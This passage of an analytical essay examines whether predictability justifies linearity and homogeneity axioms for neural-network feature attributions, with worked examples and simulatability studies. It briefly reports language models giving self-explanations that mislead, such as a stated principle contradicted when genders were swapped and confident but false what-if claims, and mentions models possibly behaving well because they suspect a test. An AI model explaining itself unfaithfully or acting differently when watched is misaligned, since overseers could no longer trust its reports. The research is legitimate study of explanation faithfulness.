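# Predictability as a reason for linearity and nonnegative homogeneity in explanations of neural networks

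## The argument and the notions it uses

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as a score for the label "cat", through many layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. Nobody can see from its millions of weights why one image got a high score. Feature attribution, a common way to explain such a result, gives each input feature (a pixel, a word, a blood value) a number for how much it contributed to the output. Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods, which often disagree about the same prediction, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. One way to choose among them is by axioms, which are general properties that a good attribution method should have.

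*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) briefly argues that attribution methods should have two properties, linearity and nonnegative homogeneity. Roughly, linearity means that the attributions for a sum of two models are the sum of their attributions, and nonnegative homogeneity means that doubling the input and the baseline (the reference input) doubles every attribution. The argument is that explaining a model is closely related to predicting how it responds when its input changes, and that the two properties describe a form of predictability. Whether this argument works depends on what an attribution is and how a method computes it.

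### Attributions and baselines

The model F maps n input features to a single number. For an image classifier, this is often the logit, the raw score for one label before the network converts its scores to probabilities. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution of F at an input x, relative to a baseline x′, as a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of feature xᵢ to F(x). Hesse and colleagues use the same definition. An attribution method is a rule that produces this list from a model, an input and usually a baseline. The definition doesn't specify what "contribution" means, and the methods and axioms are rival or complementary ways of specifying it.

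Sundararajan and colleagues use a baseline because of how people assign blame. They observe that someone who names a cause implicitly compares what happened with what would have happened without that cause. The baseline represents the absence. For image networks they use a black image, and for text they use an embedding (the list of numbers that represents a word) of all zeros. They advise choosing a baseline where the output is close to zero, so that a reader can interpret the attributions as dividing up the output itself.

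The choice of baseline can change the explanation. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies its two features, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), the Integrated Gradients method splits the output evenly, ½ to each feature. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second, because only the second differs from its baseline value. The two lists differ because they compare the input with different baselines, and neither is a mistake. Hesse and colleagues, whose own method always uses the zero baseline, concede that with this baseline features whose values are near zero tend to get low scores, and that this can mislead.

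### Three methods built on slopes

Consider a network with a single unit,

F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂),

where ReLU(z), the most common nonlinear function in such networks, equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. At the input (2, 1) the weighted sum is 2·2 − 1 = 3, which is positive, so the output is 3.

**Gradient.** The simplest attribution is the list of slopes:

aᵢ = ∂F/∂xᵢ

Each slope is the rate at which the output changes as feature i changes and the other features stay fixed. For F at (2, 1) the slopes are (2, −1), so raising x₁ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2, and raising x₂ by 0.1 lowers it by 0.1. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) motivated the use of slopes with a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The size of each weight in that model shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is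 far from linear, but close to any one image it behaves approximately like a linear model whose weights are the slopes at that image. They interpreted a steep slope as marking a pixel that needs to change very little to affect the score a lot. Their maps show the sizes of the slopes without the signs.

**Input×Gradient.** People who debug linear models usually look at each weight multiplied by the value of its feature, and the same product makes sense with slopes in place of weights:

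aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) reported in *Not Just A Black Box* that this multiplication substantially improved the slope maps. They interpreted the result as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. At (2, 1) the attributions are (2·2, 1·(−1)) = (4, −1). They sum to 3, which matches the drop in output when the input goes to (0, 0). The estimate is less reliable for individual features. Setting x₂ alone to 0 raises the output from 3 to 4, which agrees with its attribution of −1. But setting x₁ alone to 0 lowers the output from 3 to 0, a drop of 3 rather than the attributed 4, because ReLU sets negative values to 0.

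**Integrated Gradients.** Both methods so far use the slopes at one point only, and the slopes can be zero there even though the feature made all the difference. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the one-feature network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Between the baseline 0 and the input 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, but the climb is over by x = 1 and the function is flat from there on. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so Gradient and Input×Gradient both give the only feature an attribution of 0. Their remedy is to collect the slopes along the whole straight line from baseline to input:

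aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average slope in feature i along the way, and the factor in front is the distance the feature moves. In the one-feature example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is ½, the distance is 2 and the attribution is 1, the full rise in the output. For most networks there is no known formula for the integral, so in practice one averages the slopes at evenly spaced points, each of which requires one gradient evaluation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the true value.

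For F at (2, 1), with the baseline (0, 0), the points on the line are (2α, α) and the weighted sum is 3α. This is positive everywhere except at the start, so the slopes stay at (2, −1) and Integrated Gradients gives (4, −1), the same as Input×Gradient. The output at (0, 1) is also 0, so that point is just as good a baseline by the near-zero test. With this baseline, the weighted sum is 4α − 1, which is negative for the first quarter of the line, so the average slope in x₁ drops to 1.5. Since x₂ stays at 1 along the line, its attribution is 0. The attributions are therefore (3, 0), which no longer match Input×Gradient because the second feature's negative contribution is missing.

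Both lists, (4, −1) and (3, 0), sum to 3, as completeness requires. Completeness is the property that the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), and Integrated Gradients always has it. Sarpong and Commey give a two-step proof. Write g(α) for the output at the point x′ + α(x − x′) on the line. By the chain rule, g′(α) is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the slope in feature i at that point. Integrating g′(α) from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′), and integrating the sum over features gives the sum of the attributions, so the two are equal.

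Gradient lacks completeness even in the small example, where the slopes sum to 1. Whether Input×Gradient is complete depends on the model. It can be complete for a nonlinear model, so Sarpong and Commey's claim that it is complete only when the model is linear is too strong. The network F is not linear, since F(1, 0) = 2 and F(0, 1) = 0 but F(1, 1) = 1. Wherever F has slopes, though, Input×Gradient is complete relative to the zero baseline. Where 2x₁ exceeds x₂, the attributions sum to the output, 2x₁ − x₂, and where x₂ exceeds 2x₁, the attributions and the output are all zero. This holds because F scales with its input, a property the 2021 paper uses.

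### Why researchers turned to axioms

Before 2017, researchers mostly judged attribution methods by experiment. One test scrambles the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the score falls, which should be a long way if those pixels matter. Sundararajan and colleagues object that a scrambled image may be unlike anything the network met in training, so the score could fall for that reason alone. Another test measures how much of the attribution lies inside a box drawn around the object. But a network may also use the surroundings, and in Sundararajan and colleagues' picture of a cabbage butterfly, some of the attribution falls on the leaf. They could not think of an empirical test that separated three possible sources of an odd result: the altered data, a badly behaved model and a badly behaved attribution method. For example, if a method attributes the score to the background,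 it may have failed, or it may have correctly shown that the model relies on the background.

An axiom avoids the difficulty because one can prove that a method satisfies it without running any experiment. Sundararajan and colleagues gloss the word as "desirable characteristics", so an axiom in this literature is a requirement someone proposes, with no suggestion that it is self-evident. They state six:

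- **Sensitivity (a):** if input and baseline differ in one feature only, and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero attribution.
- **Sensitivity (b):** a feature on which the output never depends gets an attribution of zero.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions.
- **Completeness:** the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.
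- **Linearity:** the attribution of a·F₁ + b·F₂ is a times the attribution of F₁ plus b times the attribution of F₂.
- **Symmetry preservation:** two features that are interchangeable in the model, with equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, get equal attributions.

Integrated Gradients satisfies all six. According to Hesse and colleagues, Gradient and Input×Gradient satisfy four but, for networks in general, fail sensitivity (a) and completeness.

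Sundararajan and colleagues do not insist on all of these equally. Sensitivity (a) and implementation invariance are the two that "every attribution method must satisfy". Of linearity they write only that "we'd like" it, on the intuition that attributions should preserve any linearity within the network. It nevertheless does a good deal of work for them. They cite a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, by which the only methods that satisfy linearity, completeness, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance are those that accumulate slopes along paths from baseline to input. Integrated Gradients is then the only method using a single path that also preserves symmetry. (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, include a further axiom, non-decreasing positivity, when they characterise the path methods. It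 rules out negative attributions where the model never decreases on the way from baseline to input.)

Linearity helps to single out a method, but that alone is not a reason to want it. Later authors have tended to accept it without argument. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) reject completeness and sensitivity as overly restrictive and keep only linearity, as "a reasonable property for any attribution method to satisfy". Hesse and colleagues did more than call linearity reasonable, though only in passing.

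### The passage of 2021

Their paper is mainly about computing attributions faster. An attribution prior is a penalty that developers add to the training objective to push a network away from features it should not use, such as a patient's ethnicity or a telltale background. Training with one requires a new attribution at every step, which is very slow with Integrated Gradients because each attribution can take up to 300 gradient evaluations. Hesse and colleagues therefore consider only networks in which multiplying the input by any nonnegative number multiplies the output by the same number. They prove that for these networks Input×Gradient equals Integrated Gradients with the zero baseline, so one gradient evaluation is enough. The network F above is one of them, which is why the two methods agreed on (4, −1).

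On these networks the attributions scale as well. At (4, 2), twice the original input, F has the output 6 and the attributions (8, −2). Hesse and colleagues make a new axiom out of this. An attribution method A satisfies nonnegative homogeneity if

A(F, αx, αx′) = α · A(F, x, x′) for every α ≥ 0.

Hesse and colleagues introduce nonnegative homogeneity as "another desirable axiom", in line with intuition about how attribution should work. The main text gives no further reason at that point. In an appendix of proofs in the supplement, they ask "Why is nonnegative homogeneity a desirable axiom for attribution methods?" and answer in three sentences, the first of which is "Explainability is closely related to predictability."

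The authors needed the passage only to defend the adjective "desirable". The paper's theorems and its measurements of speed and accuracy don't depend on it. This matters when judging the passage, which is a remark and doesn't define explainability, predictability or understanding. The idea returns once in the main text, where the authors comment on an experiment with low-contrast images and conclude that their networks "behave more predictably with contrast changes than regular DNNs" (deep neural networks). There "predictably" describes the network's behavior, whereas the axiom in the supplement is a property of the attribution method.

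### The argument as premises

Written out in order, the three sentences amount to this:

1. Someone who knows how a model behaves when its input changes in certain ways thereby has some understanding of the model.
2. Linearity and nonnegative homogeneity each describe a form of predictability.
3. So both axioms are generally desirable, and they make for a more complete understanding of the model's behaviour.

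The first premise makes predictive knowledge sufficient for some understanding of a model, but leaves open whether it is necessary. It also covers only "certain changes", so an explanation need not predict the model's response to every change. These limits make the premise easier to accept, but they also weaken the conclusions it can support.

The second premise raises more difficulty than the first, which is about how a model's output responds to a changed input. The axioms are about attributions, and linearity compares different models at the same input. To connect the two premises, the argument needs the unstated assumption that a reader can learn something about the model's responses from a regular pattern in the attributions. Completeness is an obvious candidate for this link because it ties attributions to outputs, but the passage does not mention it.

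The question in bold is only about homogeneity. Hesse and colleagues treat linearity as an established axiom, citing Sundararajan and colleagues, and support homogeneity by its similarity to linearity. But Sundararajan and colleagues defended linearity by the intuition about preserving structure and did not mention prediction in that defense. Hesse and colleagues added the claim that linearity is valuable because it makes something predictable, and this claim needs as much support as the one about homogeneity.

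The conclusion calls linearity and nonnegative homogeneity only "generally desirable", which allows for exceptions and for other virtues to outweigh the two axioms. The stronger thesis that an explanation must satisfy both axioms needs a fourth premise, that no explanation can enable a reader to predict a model's responses without them. Hesse and colleagues neither state nor argue for this premise, and it does not follow from what they do say, since an axiom can help readers predict a model without being necessary for prediction. One attribution method that lacked an axiom and still let its readers predict the model well would refute the fourth premise but not the original conclusion. Defending the original conclusion requires showing that each axiom lets a reader predict something about the model that would otherwise be harder to know.

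## Is explaining a model the same as predicting its responses?

The first premise, that knowing how a model behaves under certain changes gives some understanding of it, is a machine-learning version of an older idea that explaining an event and predicting it are essentially the same. Philosophers of science debated this idea from 1948 until the late 1960s. Most came to reject it, and their reasons also apply to neural networks.

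### The symmetry thesis

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, treat an explanation as an argument whose conclusion describes the event being explained. The premises are general laws and statements of the particular conditions at the time. Their first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment and then rises fast. The conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube with some mercury in it and that it is in hot water. The laws describe how much glass and mercury expand when heated and how slowly glass conducts heat. These premises imply that the glass expands first, which leaves more room for the mercury, and that the mercury then expands more than the glass did. The explanation is sound only if the conclusion follows logically from the premises, the derivation needs the laws, and the premises are testable and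 true.

Anyone who had those premises could have derived the drop and the rise in advance. Hempel and Oppenheim conclude that the same analysis applies to prediction, and that the difference between explanation and prediction is "of a pragmatic character" because it depends on whether the person already knows that the event has occurred. This view became known as the symmetry thesis.

The thesis combines two claims. The first is that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. Hempel and Oppenheim state this outright, and so they consider it incomplete to explain that a car overturned because a tire blew out at high speed, since nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone. The second claim is that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. This claim has the most famous counterexamples, but Hesse and colleagues need something closer to it than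 to the first, because their premise goes from knowing a model's responses to understanding the model.

### Predictions that explain nothing

We can predict rain from a falling barometer because rain usually follows, but the barometer doesn't explain the rain. Low air pressure causes both the barometer's fall and the rain. Douglas (2009) recalls this example in a history of the debate in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*.

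The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives two more cases. One can derive the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun, and this explains the shadow. One can also use the same laws to derive the pole's height from its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. In the other case, which comes from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, a man regularly takes birth control pills. One can use the true generalization that no man who takes the pills gets pregnant to predict that he won't, but the pills have nothing to do with it. According to Salmon, irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations".

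All of these have counterparts in models. Suppose a bank's model scores applicants by income alone, and richer applicants tend to live in certain postcodes. Someone who knows only the postcodes can predict the scores fairly well, even though postcodes don't affect the scores. The flagpole corresponds to reasoning backwards from output to input. If the network F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) outputs 3 when x₂ is 1, then x₁ must be 2, but the output is not the reason x₁ is 2. An explanation that credits a feature the model ignores is like the pills, even if its prediction is right. Sensitivity (b) rules this out for attributions.

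A copy of a network with the same weights gives the same output for every input, so it predicts the network perfectly. But having the copy doesn't help anyone understand the original, because the copy is just as hard to understand. Being able to predict a model's outputs is therefore not enough to explain it.

A defender can reply that the premise is about knowledge, and that someone with a copy of the model doesn't know how it responds until they run it. This seems right, but it makes the premise more demanding, because a person must then be able to work out the responses without running the model, from something short enough to keep in mind. Douglas reaches a similar position by way of Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows every fact about a deterministic world and can calculate everything that will happen. Salmon argued in 1978 that we would still want explanations if we had such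 powers, but later wrote that the demon would have no occasion to ask why. Douglas replies that people, unlike the demon, have finite minds and need explanations to organize a complex world so that they can reach new predictions by thinking. A network with millions of weights presents the same difficulty on a smaller scale, and having a copy of it doesn't help.

### What would have happened otherwise

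Pushing a barometer's needle down by hand does not bring rain. The philosopher James Woodward built an account of causal explanation on differences of this kind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) sets out. On this account, C causes E if there is a possible intervention on C that would change E. An intervention is an experimental manipulation of C that affects E, if at all, only by way of C. An explanation of why E has its actual value then needs three things:

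- a generalization E = f(C) that holds under at least some interventions on C
- the actual value of C, from which the actual value of E follows
- an answer to how E would have differed if C had been different.

Woodward speaks of "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". The encyclopedia's example is the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire. Coulomb's law, with the shape of the wire and its charge, gives the strength of the field. The same law gives the field that would have resulted if someone had bent the wire into a loop. The color of the wire is not part of the explanation because repainting the wire would not change the field. Similarly, the birth control pills do not explain why the man is not pregnant, because he would not be pregnant without them either.

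A generalization of this kind can explain even if it doesn't hold everywhere. By Hooke's law, a spring pulls back with a force proportional to how far it is stretched, but only up to a limit. A network's slopes can also be accurate only within a range. At (2, 1), the slopes of F are (2, −1), and they give the exact output after any change that keeps 2x₁ − x₂ from going below zero. At (1, 3) they would give −1, while the actual output is 0. The phrase "certain changes" in the premise is therefore less evasive than it may seem. A reader can have real explanatory knowledge that holds for some range of changes and fails outside it, as long as they know roughly where the range ends.

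Woodward's account suits neural networks unusually well. An experimenter can repeatedly change any input feature, hold the others fixed and rerun the network, which no historian or geologist can do with their subject. What-if questions about the output therefore have definite answers that anyone with access to the network can check. The account also gives the premise its best philosophical support, because it implies that someone who knows how the output would respond to a range of input changes knows part of why the output is what it is.

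This does not rule out a copy of the model, however, because its owner can answer every what-if question about inputs by running the copy on the altered input. But the owner lacks the generalization in a form they can use, and what they can use again depends on what fits in a human mind.

Another objection comes from philosophers who hold that explaining something means describing the mechanism that produces it, including its parts and how they are organized. A correct relation between input and output is not enough. For example, a randomized trial can show that a drug brings about recovery without revealing how it works. By this standard, knowing that doubling an image's contrast doubles its score explains little if nobody knows what the network's layers do. Hesse and colleagues can accept this, since they promise an understanding of the model's behavior. But a reader who wants to know how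 the network computes its answer will need a different kind of explanation.

### Three things one might predict

"Predictability" can mean being able to predict a model's output on a new input, the change in its output after a chosen change to the input, or the explanation itself. The choice among these meanings matters for the two axioms.

Predicting a model's new output is mathematically almost the same as predicting the change in output, since anyone who knows F(x) can work out one from the other. The two tasks differ in where the new input comes from. Suppose a bank's model uses income but not postcode. Income and postcode are correlated among new applicants, so a person can predict the model's decisions well from postcode. If an experimenter changes only the postcode, the same person will predict a change in output that doesn't happen. Accurate predictions on new inputs from the usual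 source can therefore depend entirely on features that correlate with the output but don't affect it, and changing those features deliberately is the way to find out.

Predicting an explanation is different from predicting the model's responses. A reader who knows that F scales with its input can predict its attributions at (4, 2) from those at (2, 1), but an explanation can be perfectly predictable and still worthless. If an attribution method assigns zero to every feature of every model, anyone can predict its results, but a reader learns nothing from it about any model. The method also satisfies both linearity and nonnegative homogeneity, because sums and multiples of zero are zero. Premise 1 concerns the model's outputs, so support for it has to come from cases where an explanation helps someone predict those outputs.

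### Testing explanations by simulation

Researchers have run such tests for several years. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed two versions. In forward simulation, people get an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they get an explanation, an input and the output, and must find how to change the input to get a different output that the experimenter has chosen. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. They list these tasks among several ways to measure interpretability, not as its definition.

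The tasks measure simulatability. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behavior on new inputs. They ran what they describe as the first tests to isolate the effect of explanations on simulatability. They also replaced the counterfactual task with one that is easier to run at scale, in which people see an altered input and predict the output. Most later work uses this version.

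Their 32 participants were undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. One network classified movie reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made predictions first without explanations and then on the same items with them, so the difference between rounds measures what the explanations added. In the forward test, the explanations were for examples that weren't in the test, because an explanation can easily give away the output it explains. Hase and Bansal also chose the items so that the network was wrong as often as it was right. Otherwise, as in the barometer problem, a participant could have scored well by judging the review and ignoring the network.

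The study compared five kinds of explanation and collected 2,166 responses. LIME, the closest of the five to an attribution, fits a linear model to the network's outputs on many variations of a single input. Participants saw five features with their weights. On the census data, LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71%, with a margin of error of 9 points either way. On the movie reviews it added 1 point, which chance could easily explain. The only other clear gain came from explanations that showed a similar example the model had stored, which added 9.5 points in the counterfactual test but nothing in the forward test. These two gains were the only statistically significant results among twenty comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that any of the methods worked, although with so few participants it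 could have missed real effects.

In one of the failures, the network had rated as positive a review that called a film "bittersweet" and rich with human events. The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and "human" with "devoid". LIME's five weights were all below 0.04, next to a constant term of 0.91, so the explanation gave no reason to expect that changing a few words would matter. But the rating turned negative, and only 7 of 13 participants predicted this after seeing explanations of various kinds.

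Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted the system's responses better with the explanations they rated highly. This matters because a feeling of understanding is the obvious alternative to prediction as a sign that an explanation has worked. Douglas cites the philosopher J. D. Trout's argument that this feeling can come from overconfidence and hindsight alone. If so, we need an external check, and prediction is the natural candidate.

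### Language models as subjects and as judges

By 2026 much of this research had moved to large language models, which can explain their answers in words. Other language models usually take the place of the human participants. The design still has two phases, which *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes out for a comparison between feature attributions put into words and rationales that a model writes for its own answers:

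ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′)  and  ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′)

Here P is the predictor, x is the original input, y is the model's answer to x, e is the explanation, and x′ is the altered input (elsewhere, x′ is a baseline). The explanation helped if ŷ₂ matches the model's actual answer to x′ more often than ŷ₁ does.

An explanation may also fail to settle how the model would answer an altered question, x′. For example, a model's explanation might be that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea one. This does not settle whether the model would answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, since that also depends on the weight it assigns to a dollar bill. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), annotators therefore judge whether the explanation, together with the original question and answer, logically settles the model's answer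 to x′. Precision is the share of settled cases in which the annotators' answer matches the model's.

**A positive result.** Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 language models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short profiles, for example whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was about to quit, and explained their answers. There were seven datasets, including one of moral dilemmas, with 1,000 pairs of a question and an altered question from each. The altered questions were real entries from the same data that differed from the original in at most two features. Five other language models then predicted each model's answers with and without its explanation. Mayne and colleagues measure the benefit as the share of the possible improvement that the explanation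 delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. All 18 models had gains between 11% and 37%, which corresponded to increases of 4 to 11 percentage points. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. An explanation could help just by reminding the predictor of general facts, such as that heart disease becomes more common with age. But another capable model can supply those facts too, so the additional benefit of a model's own explanation probably came from something specific to that model.

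Depending on the model, about 5–15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, which the average does not show. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, it swerved, although a reader applying that principle would have predicted that it would go straight.

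*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines unexpected behavior in ordinary use. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the error to 1 in 30 responses. An automated pipeline produced thousands of such experiments, which Karvonen and colleagues turned into claims that a given edit would change a given behavior. They counted a claim as true if the edit had shifted the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it had shifted it by at most 15.

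A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then estimated how likely each claim was to be true. It saw only the conversation in one condition, and in the others it could also use one of three interpretability tools, which translate a network's internal activations into words or labeled features. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied, and predictors from OpenAI and Google did no better with them. The tools' outputs nearly always described both the feature that the edit targeted and the behavior, but not how the two were connected. For one of the tools, only 0.6% of the true claims came with an explicit statement that the feature caused the behavior, so the predictor had to guess at causes from things that occurred together.

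Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their own behavior. On new cases, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the what-if claims in them were confident and specific but often false. Whether an explanation harms prediction therefore depends partly on the predictor. A strong predictor can already work out much from the conversation, so it has more accuracy to lose.

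These results are compatible with those of Mayne and colleagues, because the explanations were of different kinds. There is also far less to explain in a profile with a handful of features than in a free conversation. But together, the two sets of results make it hard to generalize about whether explanations of language models help with prediction.

Karvonen and colleagues also faced a practical version of the exact-copy problem. They did not let the predictor alter the prompt or the activations, because otherwise it could have run the experiment, or something close to it, and read off the answer. They concede that doing well on their test is not useful in itself, since anyone with access to the model can do as well by running it. They defend the test as a proxy for harder questions that nobody can settle by rerunning the model, such as whether it behaved well because it suspected a test.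 This defense makes sense only if an explanation has value beyond the predictions used to check it.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examined what the predictors in these tests rely on. Its predictors, again language models, received examples of a text classifier's decisions, with or without explanations, and then predicted its decisions on new texts. The explanations included word attributions, higher-level concepts and written rationales. As in the 2020 study, the classifier was wrong on half of the test items, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 0.5.

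Yet on several datasets, predictors scored above 0.7 after seeing only the task description and the class names, with no examples or explanations. That required matching at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Presumably, different language models tend to misclassify the same texts. Explanations usually raised scores a little, but the gains were small compared with the variation between settings, and the pattern reversed for one of the four predictors. The gains were clearest on hard tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance. Poché and colleagues take this as a sign that predictors mostly solve the task directly when they can, but not as proof that they ignore the explanations.

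Poché and colleagues replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the predictor couldn't just classify the text. They also tested a dummy explanation that only named the true class behind the label, such as "surgeon". It outscored every genuine concept-based method in the comparison. So even a large gain in predictive accuracy can come from an explanation that contains no information about how the classifier reaches its decisions.

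Mayne and colleagues' work is less exposed to this problem. They kept the ordinary answer names, so there was no code to leak, and they subtracted the score predictors achieved without an explanation. Their comparison with outside explanations is a further safeguard. Without such controls, a high score shows only that the predictor did well, possibly for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

### Which version of the premise survives

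One could hold that prediction is all of explanation, a necessary part of it, or a test of it. The dummy explanation and the exact copy are both counterexamples to the first view.

Whether prediction is a necessary part of explanation is less clear. Some philosophers respond to the flagpole and the pills by keeping Hempel's requirement and adding another, for instance that the explanation must cite causes. Others deny that prediction is required at all, citing quantum events that physics can explain afterwards but could not have predicted, and evolutionary biology, which in the philosopher Michael Scriven's view explains without predicting. These objections are much weaker for a trained network, because its outputs, or at least their probabilities, are repeatable, and anyone with access can try another input. If someone claims to have explained an output but can't say what even one change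 to the input would do, it's reasonable to doubt the explanation. They may have described the network's inner workings correctly without being able to trace the consequences, but we would still expect the description to imply something about what happens when someone alters the parts. The symmetry thesis requires that an explanation could have been used to predict the event it explains, whereas Douglas requires only that it lead to further predictions that can be tested.

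The strongest case for prediction is as a test of explanations, and it doesn't depend on settling what explanation is. An explanation is flawed if it leads careful readers to false predictions within its range. Correct predictions are harder to interpret, because they support the explanation only if readers did worse without it and could not have succeeded by solving the task themselves or decoding the labels. A lack of improvement is also ambiguous, since readers may not have used the explanation.

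Hesse and colleagues, however, need more than a test, because their premise is that a certain kind of predictive knowledge already amounts to some understanding. Woodward's account supports a restricted form of this premise. Someone has some understanding of a model's behavior if they have a rule for how its output responds to chosen changes in the input, know roughly where the rule holds, and can apply it without running the model. Requiring chosen changes excludes the barometer, and requiring a rule that a person can apply excludes the copy. "Doubling the input doubles the output" is such a rule for the network F. The premise supports an axiom about attributions only if a reader can derive such a rule from the attributions.

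## Linearity: what it says and what it predicts

An attribution method A is linear if, for all models F and G, all numbers a and b, and every input x and baseline x′,

A(aF + bG, x, x′) = a · A(F, x, x′) + b · A(G, x, x′).

The model aF + bG outputs a times F's output plus b times G's. Only the model changes in the equation, while the input and baseline stay the same. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain that the attributions for an average of several models must therefore be the average of those models' attributions, and that doubling a model's outputs must double its attributions. Economists and game theorists often use a weaker axiom, additivity, which covers only plain sums F + G.

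The axiom applies to nonlinear models too. Integrated Gradients satisfies it even for highly curved networks, because the slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes, and averaging along a line preserves this. The axiom is unrelated to linear surrogates, such as those LIME fits. It also differs from homogeneity, which concerns scaling the input rather than the model. For example, the model k(x) = ReLU(x − 1) outputs 1 at x = 2 and 0 at the baseline 0, so Integrated Gradients gives its only feature an attribution of 1. For the doubled model 2k, the attribution is 2, as linearity requires. If we instead double the input to 4, k outputs 3 and the attribution is 3, a change that linearity doesn't constrain.

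### Averaging two networks

Developers often average the outputs of several networks to get a more accurate one. Take F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), G(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and their average H = ½F + ½G, at the input (2, 1) with the baseline (0, 0):

| Model | Output | Slopes | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | (2, −1) | (4, −1) |
| G | 3 | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| H | 3 | (1.5, 0) | (3, 0) |

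Anyone who has the first two rows can work out the third without running H. The third row shows that the effects of x₂ on the two networks cancel in the average, so H is 1.5x₁ near (2, 1).

Maps that show the slopes without their signs are not linear. These maps are (2, 1) for F and (1, 1) for G. Their average is (1.5, 1), but the correct map for H is (1.5, 0). Someone who averaged the two maps would wrongly conclude that H responds to x₂ near this input.

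Linearity also lets us explain why a classifier scored an image higher for "cat" than for "dog", by subtracting the attributions for the "dog" logit from those for the "cat" logit. A logit is usually a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer, plus a constant, so its attributions are the same weighted sum of those units' attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted attributions to preserve this kind of linearity within a network. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, had already defended additivity in a similar way, arguing that if a system consists of independent processes whose results add up, we can attribute each result separately and then add the attributions.

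In all these cases, linearity lets us predict an explanation from other explanations. But the first premise of the 2021 argument is about changed inputs, and replacing F with H doesn't change the input. Suppose x₂ rises from 1 to 5. The output of F falls to 0, that of G rises to 7, and that of H rises to 3.5. We can't predict this from the attributions at (2, 1), and H's slopes there would lead us to expect its output to stay at 3. Linearity doesn't help because it doesn't relate the attributions at one input to those at another. For example, a method that used Integrated Gradients wherever x₁ is below 10 and gave zero to every feature elsewhere would still be linear.

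Hesse and colleagues say that linearity describes "a form of predictability", which is therefore true of attributions but not, so far, of models. They cite the axiom about combining networks, which also holds for nonlinear models. The axiom doesn't help predict a combined model's outputs, because anyone who knows the outputs of F and G can average them without attributions. The claim would be true of models if "linearity" meant that the model itself was linear, since anyone who knows a linear model's weights can predict all of its outputs.

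### What linearity adds for additive models

Linearity does better in combination with completeness and sensitivity (b), the axiom that an unused feature gets zero. Together, the three axioms determine the attributions of every additive model, which is a model of the form

F(x) = c + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

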